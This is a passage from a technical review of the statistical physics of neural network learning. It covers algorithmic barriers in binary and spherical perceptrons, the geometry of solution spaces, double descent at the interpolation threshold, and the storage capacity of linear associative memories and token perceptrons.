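The two conditions begin at very different loads in the binary perceptron, whose weights are +1 or −1. Typical solutions have a gap at every positive load, but physicists conjecture that the overlap gap property starts only at a load of about 0.77, not far below the capacity of 0.833. Heuristic message-passing algorithms find solutions up to a load of about 0.75.

Considering groups of solutions instead of pairs can give a stronger result. *Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model* (2022) does this for a variant with binary weights in which every output must lie between −κ and κ. It proves that stable algorithms fail well below the satisfiability threshold, at a load within logarithmic factors of the highest load the best known algorithms can handle.

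### Solving a harder problem instead

Adding patterns or raising the margin κ makes a problem harder, but any solution to the harder problem also solves the original. For example, weights that satisfy 12 patterns per weight at κ = −1 also satisfy any subset of 10 patterns per weight at κ = −1.5. An algorithm that cannot solve a problem directly can therefore add random patterns or raise κ, solve the harder version and return those weights.

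A referee used this argument to show that message passing works in part of the region where typical overlaps have a gap. In the phase diagram of Annesi and colleagues, the line where the gap appears rises as the margin becomes less negative, until it meets the capacity curve at margin κ* and load α*. Close to this point, on the side without a gap, message passing can solve problems with loads up to nearly α*. It can therefore solve every problem with a margin more negative than κ* and a load below α*. The overlap gap property would rule out the algorithm, so it cannot hold for any of these problems.

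Solutions found this way are atypical for the original problem, because they meet a stricter margin than it requires and only an exponentially small share of its solutions do. Annesi and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm exists for margins below κ* and loads above α*.

### Exact limits for a class of algorithms

Theorems from 2026 determine the best possible performance of *Lipschitz* algorithms. When the input to such an algorithm changes, its output moves at most L times as far as the input did, where L does not grow with N. This class includes approximate message passing and many gradient-based methods. *Algorithmic Threshold for High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit I* (Huang, Sellke and Sun, 2026) treats both spherical and binary weights. *Projection pursuit* is the search for a direction along which data points have an unusual distribution. For the perceptron, the points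 are the patterns, the direction is the weight vector, and the distribution is that of the outputs.

They describe the distributions that an algorithm can produce with a random process X(t). It starts at zero, runs for one unit of time and has random steps whose size is proportional to σ_t, a non-negative number that can depend on the path so far. In the simplest case, the weights lie on the sphere and only the sizes of the outputs matter. Lipschitz algorithms can then produce, up to small errors, exactly those distributions of |X(1)| for which

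E[(σ_t − 1)²] ≤ 1/α at every time t.

If σ is always 1, X(1) has a standard normal distribution, like the output of a random weight vector. To produce any other distribution, σ must differ from 1, and the load limits the size of that difference. At load 4, its root-mean-square can be at most ½. At load 1 or below, σ can be zero throughout, which makes every output zero. This agrees with linear algebra, because P equations w·x = 0 have a nonzero solution whenever P is less than N.

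The usual perceptron constraint depends on the sign of the output, so handling it requires a more general version in which the process can also drift. The limit is stricter for binary weights because every weight has to end at +1 or −1.

To prove that no Lipschitz algorithm can do better, Huang and colleagues reveal the patterns gradually through noise that fades. At each moment they consider the algorithm's average output given what has been revealed so far. The Lipschitz condition restricts how this average can change as more data appears, and they use a random-matrix calculation to derive the limit on σ from this restriction. They then construct an incremental message-passing algorithm that achieves the same limit, so the threshold is exact.

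The theorem applies to maximising the sum of a bounded, continuous score over all patterns. Requiring every pattern to meet the margin corresponds to a discontinuous score, which needs an extra step. Huang and colleagues leave that step to a companion paper on constraint satisfaction, listed as in preparation in September 2026. Getting a number for a particular margin also requires solving an optimisation problem over all permitted processes. For now, we cannot use the theorem to determine how close the best Lipschitz algorithm comes to the exact capacity of 4.70 at κ = −0.5.

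### Isolated solutions with binary weights

With binary weights, almost every solution is *isolated*, meaning that reaching another solution requires flipping a fixed fraction of the N weights. This is true at every positive load, so typical solutions seem impossible to approach gradually. Yet efficient algorithms succeed at some positive loads. Physicists proposed in 2015 that these algorithms find rare solutions in large, well-connected clusters and miss the isolated ones. Two 2026 papers prove that particular classes of algorithms do miss the isolated solutions.

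*Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) considers algorithms whose output barely changes when Gaussian noise replaces a small part of the data. For large N, such an algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability at most (3√17 − 9)/4, or about 0.842. If it finds some solution with probability approaching one, the probability that this solution is isolated tends to zero.

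Gong and colleagues consider what happens near an isolated solution when the data change slightly. A stable algorithm must give almost the same answer as before, so if it reliably finds isolated solutions, the new problem must have exactly one solution near the old one. They use a correlation inequality to show that there is a real chance of having none or several nearby.

*Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (Li and Schoenbach, 2026) proves a stronger bound for a different class, *online* algorithms. The probability that an online algorithm finds an isolated solution tends to zero, however much computing time it has. At each step, the algorithm reads one input component of every pattern and must choose the corresponding weight before it reads the next component. Once it has fixed all but the last few weights, at most one choice of the remaining ones can give an isolated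 solution, and it would have to choose each of them correctly before reading the later components.

Online algorithms can still find solutions that are not isolated. Li and Schoenbach cite a 2026 result that, at κ = 0, the best online algorithm succeeds up to a load somewhere between 0.327 and 0.367, which is less than half the capacity.

These two theorems do not apply to the spherical perceptron. Baldassi and colleagues found that, up to capacity, even typical solutions with continuous weights have other solutions around them at every distance. Something else must therefore explain why gradient descent falls short at negative margins.

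### Rare but well-connected regions

The solutions that algorithms find in the binary perceptron have many other solutions nearby. Physicists measure this with the *local entropy*, the logarithm of the number of solutions at a given distance from a chosen one (or of their volume, if the weights are continuous). Solutions with a larger margin than required have a high local entropy. They are exponentially rare, but form dense regions that extend over large distances. These regions break up when the load reaches the *local entropy transition*. Baldassi and colleagues report that no known algorithm finds solutions of the binary perceptron above this load.

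The dense regions of solutions persist to higher loads when a few training errors are allowed. Malatesta, Passalacqua and Zecchina (2026), in *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks*, found that in the binary perceptron these regions exist beyond the load at which the overlap gap property begins for error-free solutions, and that a message-passing algorithm could still reach them. The limiting load rises with the permitted training error. This matters in practice because training of large language models usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum.

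The spherical perceptron has a similar central region. In *The star-shaped space of solutions of the spherical negative perceptron*, Annesi, Lauditi and colleagues (2023) calculated how many patterns the weights violate along the shortest arc between two solutions. At κ = −0.5 and load 1, the arc between two typical solutions always passes through weights that violate some patterns. But almost every typical solution has an error-free arc to any solution with a margin above about −0.17. The largest margin at this load is about 0.47, so these central solutions, called the *kernel*, cover a wide range of margins.

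This makes the solution space *star-shaped*, so one arc into the kernel and a second arc out connect one typical solution to another without errors. The kernel lies inside a larger region that is convex on the sphere, meaning that the arc between any two solutions in the region is free of errors.

Different algorithms end up in different parts of the star:

- Stochastic gradient descent with cross-entropy reaches the convex region. At low loads, the arcs between solutions from independent runs are free of errors.
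- Simulated annealing, which makes random changes and gradually accepts fewer that raise the loss, finds nearly typical solutions if it proceeds slowly.
- The classic perceptron algorithm with a small learning rate stops as soon as the constraints are met, so many patterns end up exactly at the margin. Its solutions are less robust than typical ones.

### When the star breaks up

As the load rises, error-free arcs to the centre disappear, first for the least robust solutions. At κ = −0.5, the sequence of events is roughly:

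| Load | Event |
|---|---|
| below 3.95 | perceptron-algorithm solutions lose their error-free arcs to the centre |
| about 3.95 | replica symmetry fails, and typical solutions lose their arcs |
| about 4.2 | local entropy transition, and cross-entropy solutions lose their arcs |
| 4.5 to 4.70 | gradient descent stops finding solutions |
| 4.70 | exact capacity |

Baldassi and colleagues examined the transition at a load of 4.2 with 2,000 weights, running stochastic gradient descent on the hinge loss five times on each of 20 sets of patterns. Below this load, the arcs between solutions were almost free of errors. Above it, errors rose suddenly along the arcs and were also high in the middle of triangles formed by three solutions. Training still found solutions above this load, but probably in separate regions.

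With continuous weights, the break-up of the dense region therefore does not determine where gradient descent fails. Annesi and colleagues suggest that gradient descent tends to find highly atypical solutions and fails when these become inaccessible. They know of no method for calculating the load at which this happens. One would first need to describe which solutions gradient descent tends to find at a given learning rate, and nobody has done this.

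Two solutions may be connected even if the arc between them has errors, because a curved path might avoid the errors. Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network*, searched for such paths in the tree committee machine. They started two copies of the network at different solutions and let both move randomly at low loss, with a penalty whenever the copies drifted farther apart than their closest distance so far. This let the copies approach each other without being pulled along a straight line.

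Zambon and colleagues found that, near the interpolation threshold, the low-loss region has narrow spikes joined by winding paths through a confined area. The spikes help gradient descent but can trap methods that try to sample all solutions evenly. With many more weights than patterns, the spikes disappear and the low-loss region becomes flat, extended and easy to sample.

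## Why does test error peak at the interpolation threshold?

Test error is the share of new examples a network gets wrong. As the number of parameters grows, this error often falls, then rises to a peak near N*, where the network has barely enough parameters to fit its training examples, and then falls again. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) named this pattern *double descent*. Jamming explains where the peak lies, but the peak's height depends mainly on how much noise the network has to fit and how strongly the fit magnifies that noise.

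The peak in test error was known before it was called double descent. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) traces it to work on linear classifiers and the perceptron in 1989 and 1990. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) credits Siegfried Bös and Manfred Opper with first observing it in neural networks, in 1996.

### A cusp in digit classification

Spigler and colleagues looked for the peak in test error on the task they had used to measure N*, which was to classify MNIST digits as even or odd from ten components of each image. They trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers on 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 images. The layers were 1 to 3,000 units wide, so the networks ranged from about 20 parameters to about 36 million. Training minimised the quadratic hinge loss for up to 500,000 steps, without regularisation.

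For all three training sets, test error fell at first, rose to a sharp peak at N*, and then declined slowly. Dividing each network's size by the N* of its training set aligns the three peaks, so the peak occurs at the fitting threshold rather than at a fixed network size. Networks with two hidden layers showed the same pattern.

Spigler and colleagues also recorded the lowest test error that each network reached during training. The curve of these minimum errors has no cusp. Networks near N* reach good weights and then get worse as they fit the last examples, while much smaller and much larger networks lose little by training to the end. Using the lowest test error slightly overstates the benefit of early stopping, since in practice one has to choose the stopping time with separate images.

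Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, followed up with 20 runs at each size on 10,000 images. Well beyond the threshold, the average test error followed

0.054 + 6.4/N^(1/2) − 49/N^(3/4).

This gives 6.6 per cent for 100,000 parameters, 5.9 per cent for a million and 5.6 per cent for ten million, approaching a limit of 5.4 per cent. Making the network a hundred times larger lowers the error by only about one percentage point.

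### The peak in least-squares regression

Linear regression is the simplest model with a peak in test error that we can calculate exactly. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani and Saxe, 2017) studies a linear model with N weights trained on P examples. The true output is a fixed weighted sum of the N inputs plus random noise, and training minimises the squared error. Fitting every example exactly means solving P linear equations in N unknowns, so the threshold is at N = P.

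A small example shows why test error peaks at the threshold. Suppose the true output is just the first input, and the two training inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). Both outputs should be 1, but noise raises the second to 1.1. The only weights that fit both examples are (1, 1), so an error of 0.1 in the data causes an error of 1 in the second weight. Now suppose the model has a third input, which is 0 in the first example and 1 in the second. Many weight vectors fit, and gradient descent from zero finds the shortest, which is about (1, 0.01, 0.10). The extra parameter reduces the overall error in the weights from 1 to about 0.1.

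In general, gradient descent learns separately along each principal direction of the data. Let λ measure how much the training inputs vary along one of these directions. Noise of variance σ² gives the weight along that direction an error of variance σ²/λ, so the error is largest along directions in which the inputs barely vary. With random inputs and large N, the smallest nonzero λ at load α is (√α − 1)². This is 0.17 at load 2, 0.002 at load 1.1, zero at load 1 and 0.09 at load ½. At the threshold, the data matrix is nearly singular, meaning some combinations of inputs are almost absent from the data.

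When N exceeds P, the training inputs do not vary in N − P directions. Gradient descent never changes the weights along these frozen directions, so those weights cannot fit noise. In the other directions, the input variance λ is again well above zero.

Li and Goldenfeld derive the final test error from the dynamics of training. If the weights start at zero and the true weights have mean square r, the mean squared error on new examples is

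- σ²/(1 − N/P) when N < P,
- σ²/(1 − P/N) + r(1 − P/N) when N > P.

The table gives the results of these formulas for 1,000 examples with r = 1 and σ² = 0.2. The last column uses Advani and Saxe's formula for training with an optimally strong penalty on the squared length of the weights.

| Weights N | Test error, no penalty | Test error, best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 900 | 2.0 | 0.52 |
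| 990 | 20 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | infinite | 0.56 |
| 1,100 | 2.3 | 0.60 |
| 2,000 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 1.12 | 1.12 |

The peak occurs only with both noise and poor conditioning. It vanishes when σ² = 0, although the threshold is still at N = P. It also vanishes with the best penalty, because the penalty stops the weights from growing along the poorly covered directions.

Regression does not explain why very large networks predict best. In the table, the error in the second descent falls to a minimum of 0.89 near 1,800 weights and then rises again, so it never gets as low as the error with 500 weights. Each extra weight in this model comes with an extra input that affects the true output, so the task grows with the model. Spigler and colleagues point out that the perceptron also differs from deep networks in that its test error eventually increases with N.

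### A transition in the training dynamics

Li and Goldenfeld show that training's response to disturbances also changes at N = P. If a small disturbance shifts the weights during training, further training eventually removes the shift when N < P. When N > P, a fraction 1 − P/N of the shift remains permanently, because part of it lies along the frozen directions. With twice as many weights as examples, that fraction is one half.

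Physicists call this *ergodicity breaking* because the weights no longer move in every direction open to them. It also invalidates the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, which in equilibrium relates a system's spontaneous fluctuations to its response to a push. Li and Goldenfeld compare the lasting response with the current in a superconductor, which flows without a voltage.

They attribute the good predictions of large models to the weights keeping their starting values along the frozen directions. Their formula supports this only in part. Freezing these directions keeps out noise, but it also prevents the model from learning the part of the rule that lies along them, which produces the term r(1 − P/N). If the starting weights are random, their variance adds to r in that term, so large starting weights make predictions worse.

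Near the transition, training time is proportional to 1/(1 − N/P)², so training takes a hundred times longer at 1 per cent below the threshold than at 10 per cent below. Exactly at the threshold, the test error grows as the square root of the training time, so stopping four times earlier halves it. Advani and Saxe found that, for the noise level in the table, stopping at the best moment gives a test error within 3 per cent of that obtained with the best penalty.

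### From equations to inequalities

In regression, the threshold depends only on the number of equations. For a network with K outputs trained on P examples with squared error, Belkin and colleagues expect it near P × K parameters. They trained two-layer networks on 4,000 MNIST images with ten classes, and test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or 50 hidden units. They also tested a model with fixed random features, which trains only the output weights. With 10,000 training images, its test error peaked at 10,000 features, where its classifications were useless and its output weights were largest. With more features, the weights shrank and the error fell below the minimum it had reached before the peak.

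The hinge loss requires only that each output lie beyond the margin, so the same counting does not apply. The networks that Spigler and colleagues trained on digits could fit at least eight images per parameter, so N* was far below P. N* also depends on how regular the labels are and, if the size of the outputs is fixed, on the required margin.

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, describe the interpolation threshold as a phase transition at which the estimator's variance diverges. This is accurate for regression, but a classifier's error rate cannot exceed 1, so any quantity that diverges in classification must be a different one.

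Geiger and colleagues propose the norm of the learned function, the root-mean-square size of the output f(x) over the data. Their argument starts from the *relative margin*, the required margin divided by this norm:

1. A larger relative margin requires more parameters. For a small relative margin m, they assume that the threshold rises in proportion to it, to N* + Bm, where B is a constant.
2. A network with slightly more than N* parameters can therefore reach a relative margin of at most (N − N*)/B.
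3. Training asks for an output margin of 1, so the network can satisfy every example only by enlarging its outputs to about B/(N − N*).

The norm should therefore diverge as 1/(N − N*). The assumption in the first step holds for the perceptron, where Gardner's capacity curve has a finite slope at κ = 0. In the digit experiments, the squared norm fell roughly as (N − N*)^(−2) after long training, while shorter training cut off the divergence. Geiger and colleagues chose the value of N* that made the data follow a power law, so this is a weaker test of the exponent than if they had measured N* independently.

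The exponent differs from that of regression. By the formulas above, the mean *squared* output grows as 1/|N − P|, so the norm grows as |N − P|^(−1/2), not as the |N − P|^(−2) that Geiger and colleagues quote for linear networks.

### Does a large norm cause errors?

Multiplying a network's output by a thousand changes its norm but none of its classifications, so a large norm cannot cause errors by itself. Test error depends on how far the *decision boundary*, where the output changes sign, lies from the best position.

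Geiger and colleagues link the diverging norm to the cusp in test error through the differences between networks that start from different random weights. If one network's output differs from the average output by δf at an input near the decision boundary, its boundary shifts by about δf divided by the slope of the output there. They argue that a diverging norm makes these shifts singular. But the shifts would not grow if the slope grew in proportion to δf, so the argument holds only if δf grows faster than the slope. They do not derive this, and they present the divergence as a plausible explanation of the cusp rather than a proof.

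A perceptron's test error can have a cusp at jamming even though its weights usually have a fixed length, so a peak does not require a diverging norm. In every network larger than N*, larger outputs always lower the cross-entropy loss, so Geiger and colleagues expect the norm to grow to infinity, logarithmically slowly. If a large norm alone caused errors, all these networks would eventually predict badly, not just those near the threshold.

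The shrinking relative margin is a more likely cause of the peak. Close to N*, any boundary that classifies the training data correctly must pass very close to the hardest examples, so training has almost no freedom to choose a smoother one. The diverging norm is then a sign of this constraint.

### Why larger networks keep improving

Beyond the threshold, Geiger and colleagues explain the slow decline in test error by the random starting weights, whose influence weakens as networks widen. Their calculation uses the *neural tangent kernel*,

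Θ(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂θ_k)(∂f(x′)/∂θ_k), summed over all parameters θ_k.

The kernel measures how much a training step on example x′ changes the output at x. In an infinitely wide network, the kernel is the same for every random initialization and stays constant during training. In a network with h units per layer, the kernel is a sum of about h random contributions, so its relative fluctuations are of order 1/√h. At fixed depth the number of parameters N grows as h², so these fluctuations are of order N^(−1/4). The kernel also changes during training, but only by order N^(−1/2).

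The final outputs of two networks with different initializations therefore differ by about N^(−1/4), and their boundaries shift by a similar amount. Shifts in either direction are equally likely, so their first-order effects on test error cancel. Since the average boundary is close to the best one, the remaining effect is an increase in error proportional to the square of the shift. The excess error then falls as N^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many parameters.

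The measured exponents agree only roughly with the predicted ones. When Geiger and colleagues fitted the exponents freely, the gap in error between a single network and an average of 20 networks fell as N^(−0.42) instead of N^(−0.5), and it grew as the boundary shift to the power 2.5 instead of 2. They attribute the differences to corrections that are still large at the network sizes they could train.

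### Averaging several networks

If differences between random starts cause the excess error, averaging the outputs of several networks should remove it. Geiger and colleagues averaged 20 networks at each size. Beyond N*, the test error of the average was almost independent of N, so very large networks lost most of their advantage. The excess error fell as 1/n when n networks were averaged, as expected for independent fluctuations. Close to N*, the fluctuations were too large for averaging to help much.

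The best averaged results came from networks only slightly larger than N*. The effect was clearest for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. These networks began to fit all 50,000 training images at 24 to 28 filters per layer:

| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| One network, 40 to 64 filters | 67 to 72% |
| One network, 1,280 filters | about 77.5% |
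| Average of 20 networks, 64 filters | 80.7% |

The number of weights between two convolutional layers grows as the square of the number of filters, so the 20 small networks together have about a twentieth as many of these weights as the large one. They still predict better. Geiger and colleagues suggest that networks of moderate size adapt their kernel to the data during training, which infinitely wide networks cannot do.

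A linear regression model that starts from zero weights ends at the same weights in every run on the same data, so averaging runs changes nothing. Its peak comes entirely from the sampled inputs and their noise. But in the deep networks, much of the excess error just beyond the peak comes from the random initial weights.

### Label noise

Jamming alone is not enough to produce a peak, because a network can reach the point where it first fits its training data without showing one. In *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024), networks that learned to tell 3s from 5s in MNIST improved steadily with width on both training and test images. The usual peak appeared when 20 per cent of the training labels were wrong.

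Spigler and colleagues found a cusp even with correct labels. A likely reason is that ten components per image do not always determine whether a digit is even or odd, and a label that the inputs do not determine acts like noise. The test errors support this explanation. With ten components, the error levelled off at 5.4 per cent. Geiger and colleagues estimated a limit of 2.1 per cent for the average of many networks in a separate experiment with 30 components and the same number of images.

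*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) also found a peak without adding label errors, in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. The paper concludes that double descent depends on the complexity of the data. However, natural data can contain mislabelled or ambiguous images, so this result does not separate the effect of complexity from that of noise.

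*Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) reports experiments on CIFAR-10 with 0, 10 and 20 per cent wrong labels, in which more noise raised the peak and moved it to larger networks. Jamming predicts the move because irregular labels take more parameters to fit, as they do in the linear model that mixes a rule with random labels. To explain the higher peak, we also need the magnification of noise.

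Wrong labels do little harm to small networks because these networks do not fit them. In the CIFAR experiments of *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, small networks learned mostly the correctly labelled images and fit almost none of the wrong labels. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports the same for modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders), where small models often gave the true answer even for training examples whose labels were corrupted. A network near N* has to fit the corrupted examples with almost no spare parameters.

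### Model size, data and training time

In 2019 Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues extended double descent beyond model size. As *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) restates their central definition, the *effective model complexity* of a training procedure is the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no training error. This is the inverse of N*(P), since a network with N*(P) parameters has an effective complexity of P.

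One hypothesis is that making a training procedure more complex lowers test error when its effective complexity is well below or well above the number of training examples. When the two are close, added complexity may raise or lower test error. The hypothesis does not specify how close they must be, and it does not predict a peak in every case, which is consistent with the results on MNIST with clean labels.

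Longer training also raises the effective complexity, so a large enough network can go through double descent as it trains. Adding examples can move a network across the threshold in the opposite direction, from fitting its data comfortably to barely fitting them, which can make its predictions worse. Spigler and colleagues' picture implies the same, because N*(P) is a line in the plane of network size and data size that a network can cross in either direction. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports that Nakkiran and colleagues could not reproduce this harmful effect of extra data at any model size when they stopped training early.

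*The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) reports that Nakkiran and colleagues also found that the peak grows with the share of wrong labels. Noise therefore matters for the peak along each of these axes.

### Regularisation and cross-entropy

A penalty on the weights lowers the peak by limiting how far the weights can grow to fit noise. It can also stop the network from fitting every example, which moves or removes the threshold. In regression, Li and Goldenfeld find that a weak penalty of strength c makes the peak finite, with a height proportional to 1/√c, so a penalty a hundred times weaker gives a peak ten times higher. The penalty also shifts the peak to slightly smaller models, by an amount proportional to c.

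Belkin and colleagues suggest that routine regularisation is one reason statisticians overlooked double descent for so long. In the modular arithmetic experiments, the peak appeared with several optimisers, activation functions and noise levels, and regularisation changed its shape. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues against expecting a peak when training uses early stopping and stochastic gradient descent, which may be why scaling studies of language models generally do not show one.

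These results limit what jamming can explain. The unregularised hinge loss has a sharp threshold because training stops as soon as every example meets the margin. With a regularisation penalty, the loss never reaches zero. Spigler and colleagues note that, with cross-entropy, ending training after a fixed time blurs the transition. The fitting threshold then becomes a range of sizes, but noise and poor conditioning can still produce a broad peak within that range.

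### How common are good solutions?

Far beyond the threshold, very many weight vectors fit the training data, and their predictions on new data can differ widely. Large networks might predict well because most of these solutions are good, or because training tends to find unusually good ones. *How abundant are good interpolators?* (Chen and El Alaoui, 2026) settles the question for a linear classifier at low load.

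One proved result concerns examples generated from a true direction θ*, for instance by drawing them from two overlapping Gaussian clouds whose centres lie on opposite sides of the origin along θ*. A solution is any weight vector of fixed length that classifies all the examples correctly, and it predicts better the larger its overlap with θ*. At a sufficiently low load, all but an exponentially small share of solutions have nearly the same overlap, and so nearly the same test error.

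This typical overlap is poor. It grows at most in proportion to the load α, while in their second model, where labels follow θ* only with some probability, an efficient algorithm achieves an overlap proportional to √α at very negative margins. For the Gaussian clouds, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 and one example per 100 weights, their equations give a typical solution an overlap of about 0.008, while adding up the inputs, each multiplied by its label, gives about 0.10 and also fits the examples.

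In simulations with 3,000 weights, gradient descent on the logistic loss (the two-class form of cross-entropy) clearly beat the typical solution at every load tested between 0.01 and 1. Good solutions are therefore exponentially rare in this setting, but gradient descent still finds them. Chen and El Alaoui show that an earlier heuristic analysis, which concluded that good solutions are abundant, relies on assumptions that require the two clouds to move farther apart as the number of weights grows.

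This fits the role that jamming plays in the peak. At capacity, a perceptron with κ ≥ 0 has only one solution, so gradient descent cannot find a better one, however much noise that solution fits. Adding weights makes other solutions possible again. The theorem does not cover the threshold, because its proof requires a low load. The advantage of gradient descent over typical solutions also shrinks as the number of examples per weight increases.

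## Do transformers have a capacity of the same kind?

Language models such as GPT are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words), represents each token by a vector of d numbers called its *embedding*, and predicts the next token. *Attention* layers pass information between positions in the text, and *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs) process each position separately. Experiments suggest that the MLPs store many of the facts a model can recall. Simplified versions of these layers have sharp capacities, and Gardner's curve appears in two of the capacity formulas. Researchers have measured the capacity of complete language models only by experiment, usually in bits instead of patterns.

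### Facts as inequalities

The simplest memory for facts is a d × d matrix W. Each fact pairs a key vector v, such as the embedding of "France", with a target vector u, such as the embedding of "Paris". To look up key v_i, we compute W v_i and give every target u_j the score

s_ji = u_j·(W v_i).

The answer is the target with the highest score, so the matrix stores n facts if s_ii > s_ji for every i and every j ≠ i. Each score is linear in the entries of W, so these are n(n−1) linear inequalities in d² unknowns. As in the perceptron at κ = 0, the overall size of W does not matter and the solutions form a single convex region. Unlike the perceptron's constraints, these inequalities depend on one another, because each target is also a candidate answer for every other key.

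*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim et al., 2026) proves that this memory has a sharp threshold at d² = 2n ln n when the keys and targets are independent Gaussian vectors. As n and d grow, a suitable matrix almost surely exists if d² is above 2n ln n by any fixed percentage, and almost surely does not exist if d² is below it by any fixed percentage. With d = 1,000, the matrix has a million entries and the threshold is about 46,500 facts, or one fact for every 21.5 entries, whereas a perceptron can fit two patterns per weight.

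The logarithm appears because the right target must outscore every wrong one. Suppose we scale W so that the right target scores about 1. The wrong scores then vary around zero with a standard deviation of about √n/d, and the largest of n such scores is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above zero. The right target scores highest if 1 exceeds (√n/d)√(2 ln n), or equivalently if d² exceeds 2n ln n. For d = 1,000 and 46,500 facts, the standard deviation is 0.216, and the highest wrong score is about 4.6 times that, or about 1, which equals the right target's score.

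The classical *Hebbian rule* builds W by adding one matrix per fact, whose entries are the products of the entries of u and v. It needs d² above 8n ln n, so with d = 1,000 it stores only about 13,200 facts. Under this rule, the correct scores fluctuate as much as the wrong ones, yet the correct answer must score highest for every fact. To reach the optimal constant of 2 instead of 8, Barnfield and colleagues apply the Hebbian rule to most of the d components and use the rest to raise the scores of the few facts that fail or barely succeed. They prove that no matrix can do better by finding positive multipliers for the inequalities W must satisfy, such that the multiplied inequalities add up to the contradiction 0 > 0.

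At practical sizes, these memories store more than the limiting formula predicts. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture that the threshold is closer to d² = n(2 ln n − 3 ln ln n), which would raise the capacity at d = 1,000 to about 66,700 facts. In their simulations, the fitted coefficient of the ln ln n term was −2.97.

### The link to Gardner's curve

The perceptron's capacity at large margins, about 1/κ² patterns per weight, leads to the same threshold. If we scale W so that the wrong scores have a standard deviation of one, each right score has to exceed about √(2 ln n). Competition therefore acts like a margin that grows with the number of facts n, and setting κ = √(2 ln n) gives n/d² = 1/(2 ln n).

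This argument is only heuristic, but a second result of Barnfield and colleagues makes the link exact for a weaker requirement. The right target now has to beat only the average of the highest-scoring fraction r of its competitors, which places it within the top fraction r. The capacity in facts per matrix entry is then exactly α_c(κ), the perceptron's capacity curve, at the margin

κ = φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − r))/r.

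This κ is the mean of the top fraction r of values from a standard normal distribution. For d = 1,000, the capacity is about 246,000 facts if r is 10 per cent and 123,000 if r is 1 per cent. The logarithm disappears because the mean of a fixed top share of competitors does not grow with n. But the answer is much less precise, since the top 1 per cent of 123,000 candidates is 1,230 candidates. The threshold also allows a vanishing share of facts to fail.

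In *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) independently obtained d² = 2n ln n by calculating a Gardner volume. To simplify the inequalities, they gave each key its own set of competing targets. A random matrix then ranks the right target first with probability 1/n, so it satisfies all n facts with probability e^(−n ln n). This suggests a transition when n ln n is proportional to d², the number of free parameters. The replica calculation gives the constant, and the overlap between two random solutions reaches 1 at the threshold, as in a perceptron at κ ≥ 0. They later proved the result for their simplified problem. Together with the theorem of Barnfield and colleagues, this shows that the simplification does not change the capacity of a full matrix.

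Giorlandino and colleagues also found that training a memory leaves the wrong scores normally distributed and raises the right ones to just above the required level, with less spread than under the Hebbian rule. Similarly, in a jammed perceptron with a large margin, nearly all patterns lie exactly at the margin.

### Two linear layers

If W is the product of a d × m and an m × d matrix, the memory is a two-layer linear network with m hidden units, and the rank of W is at most m. The solutions no longer form a convex set, because the average of two such matrices can have a higher rank. Giorlandino and colleagues found that the critical value of n ln n/d² is half the share of a random matrix's squared singular values that belongs to the m largest. (Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches vectors along its principal directions.)

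| Hidden units m | Critical n ln n/d² | Share of full-rank value | Entries in both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0.50 | 100% | 2d² |
| d/2 | 0.45 | 89% | d² |
| d/4 | 0.31 | 62% | d²/2 |

(The paper prints 0.46 for the middle row, but its formula gives 0.447.) With m = d/4, the two layers have half as many entries as a single full matrix but 62 per cent of its critical value.

The calculation assumes replica symmetry, which often overestimates capacity in non-convex problems. Giorlandino and colleagues proved that it gives the right threshold for the version with separate competitors. For the original problem, they proved that solutions exist below the threshold, but it is not known whether any exist above it when m is smaller than d. In simulations, the two versions lost accuracy at indistinguishable loads.

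### A perceptron that reads sequences

The *token perceptron* replaces the perceptron's input numbers with the embeddings of a sequence of tokens. In *Generalization properties of the token perceptron*, Bocchi, Negri and colleagues (2026) multiply each of L embeddings by its own d × d matrix, sum the results and divide by √(Ld). The output u is a d-dimensional vector, and the model has Ld² weights. In the storage problem, each pattern pairs a random sequence with a random unit vector y as its target. Bocchi, Negri and colleagues let L grow at fixed d and use a replica-symmetric calculation to find the number of patterns per position, P/L, at which the Gardner volume vanishes. This value depends on what counts as a correct output.

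Under *standard alignment*, the output's component along the target must be at least κ, so each pattern imposes one inequality. The capacity is

P/L = d² α_c(√d κ),

where α_c is the perceptron's capacity curve. At κ = 0 the model stores two patterns per weight for every d. The factor √d appears because the component of a random output along y has a standard deviation of 1/√d, so a fixed κ becomes a stricter requirement as d grows. At κ = 0.5, the capacity per weight falls from 0.52 patterns for d = 4 to 0.20 for d = 16. The capacity per position still rises, from about 8 to 51 patterns, because larger embeddings bring more weights.

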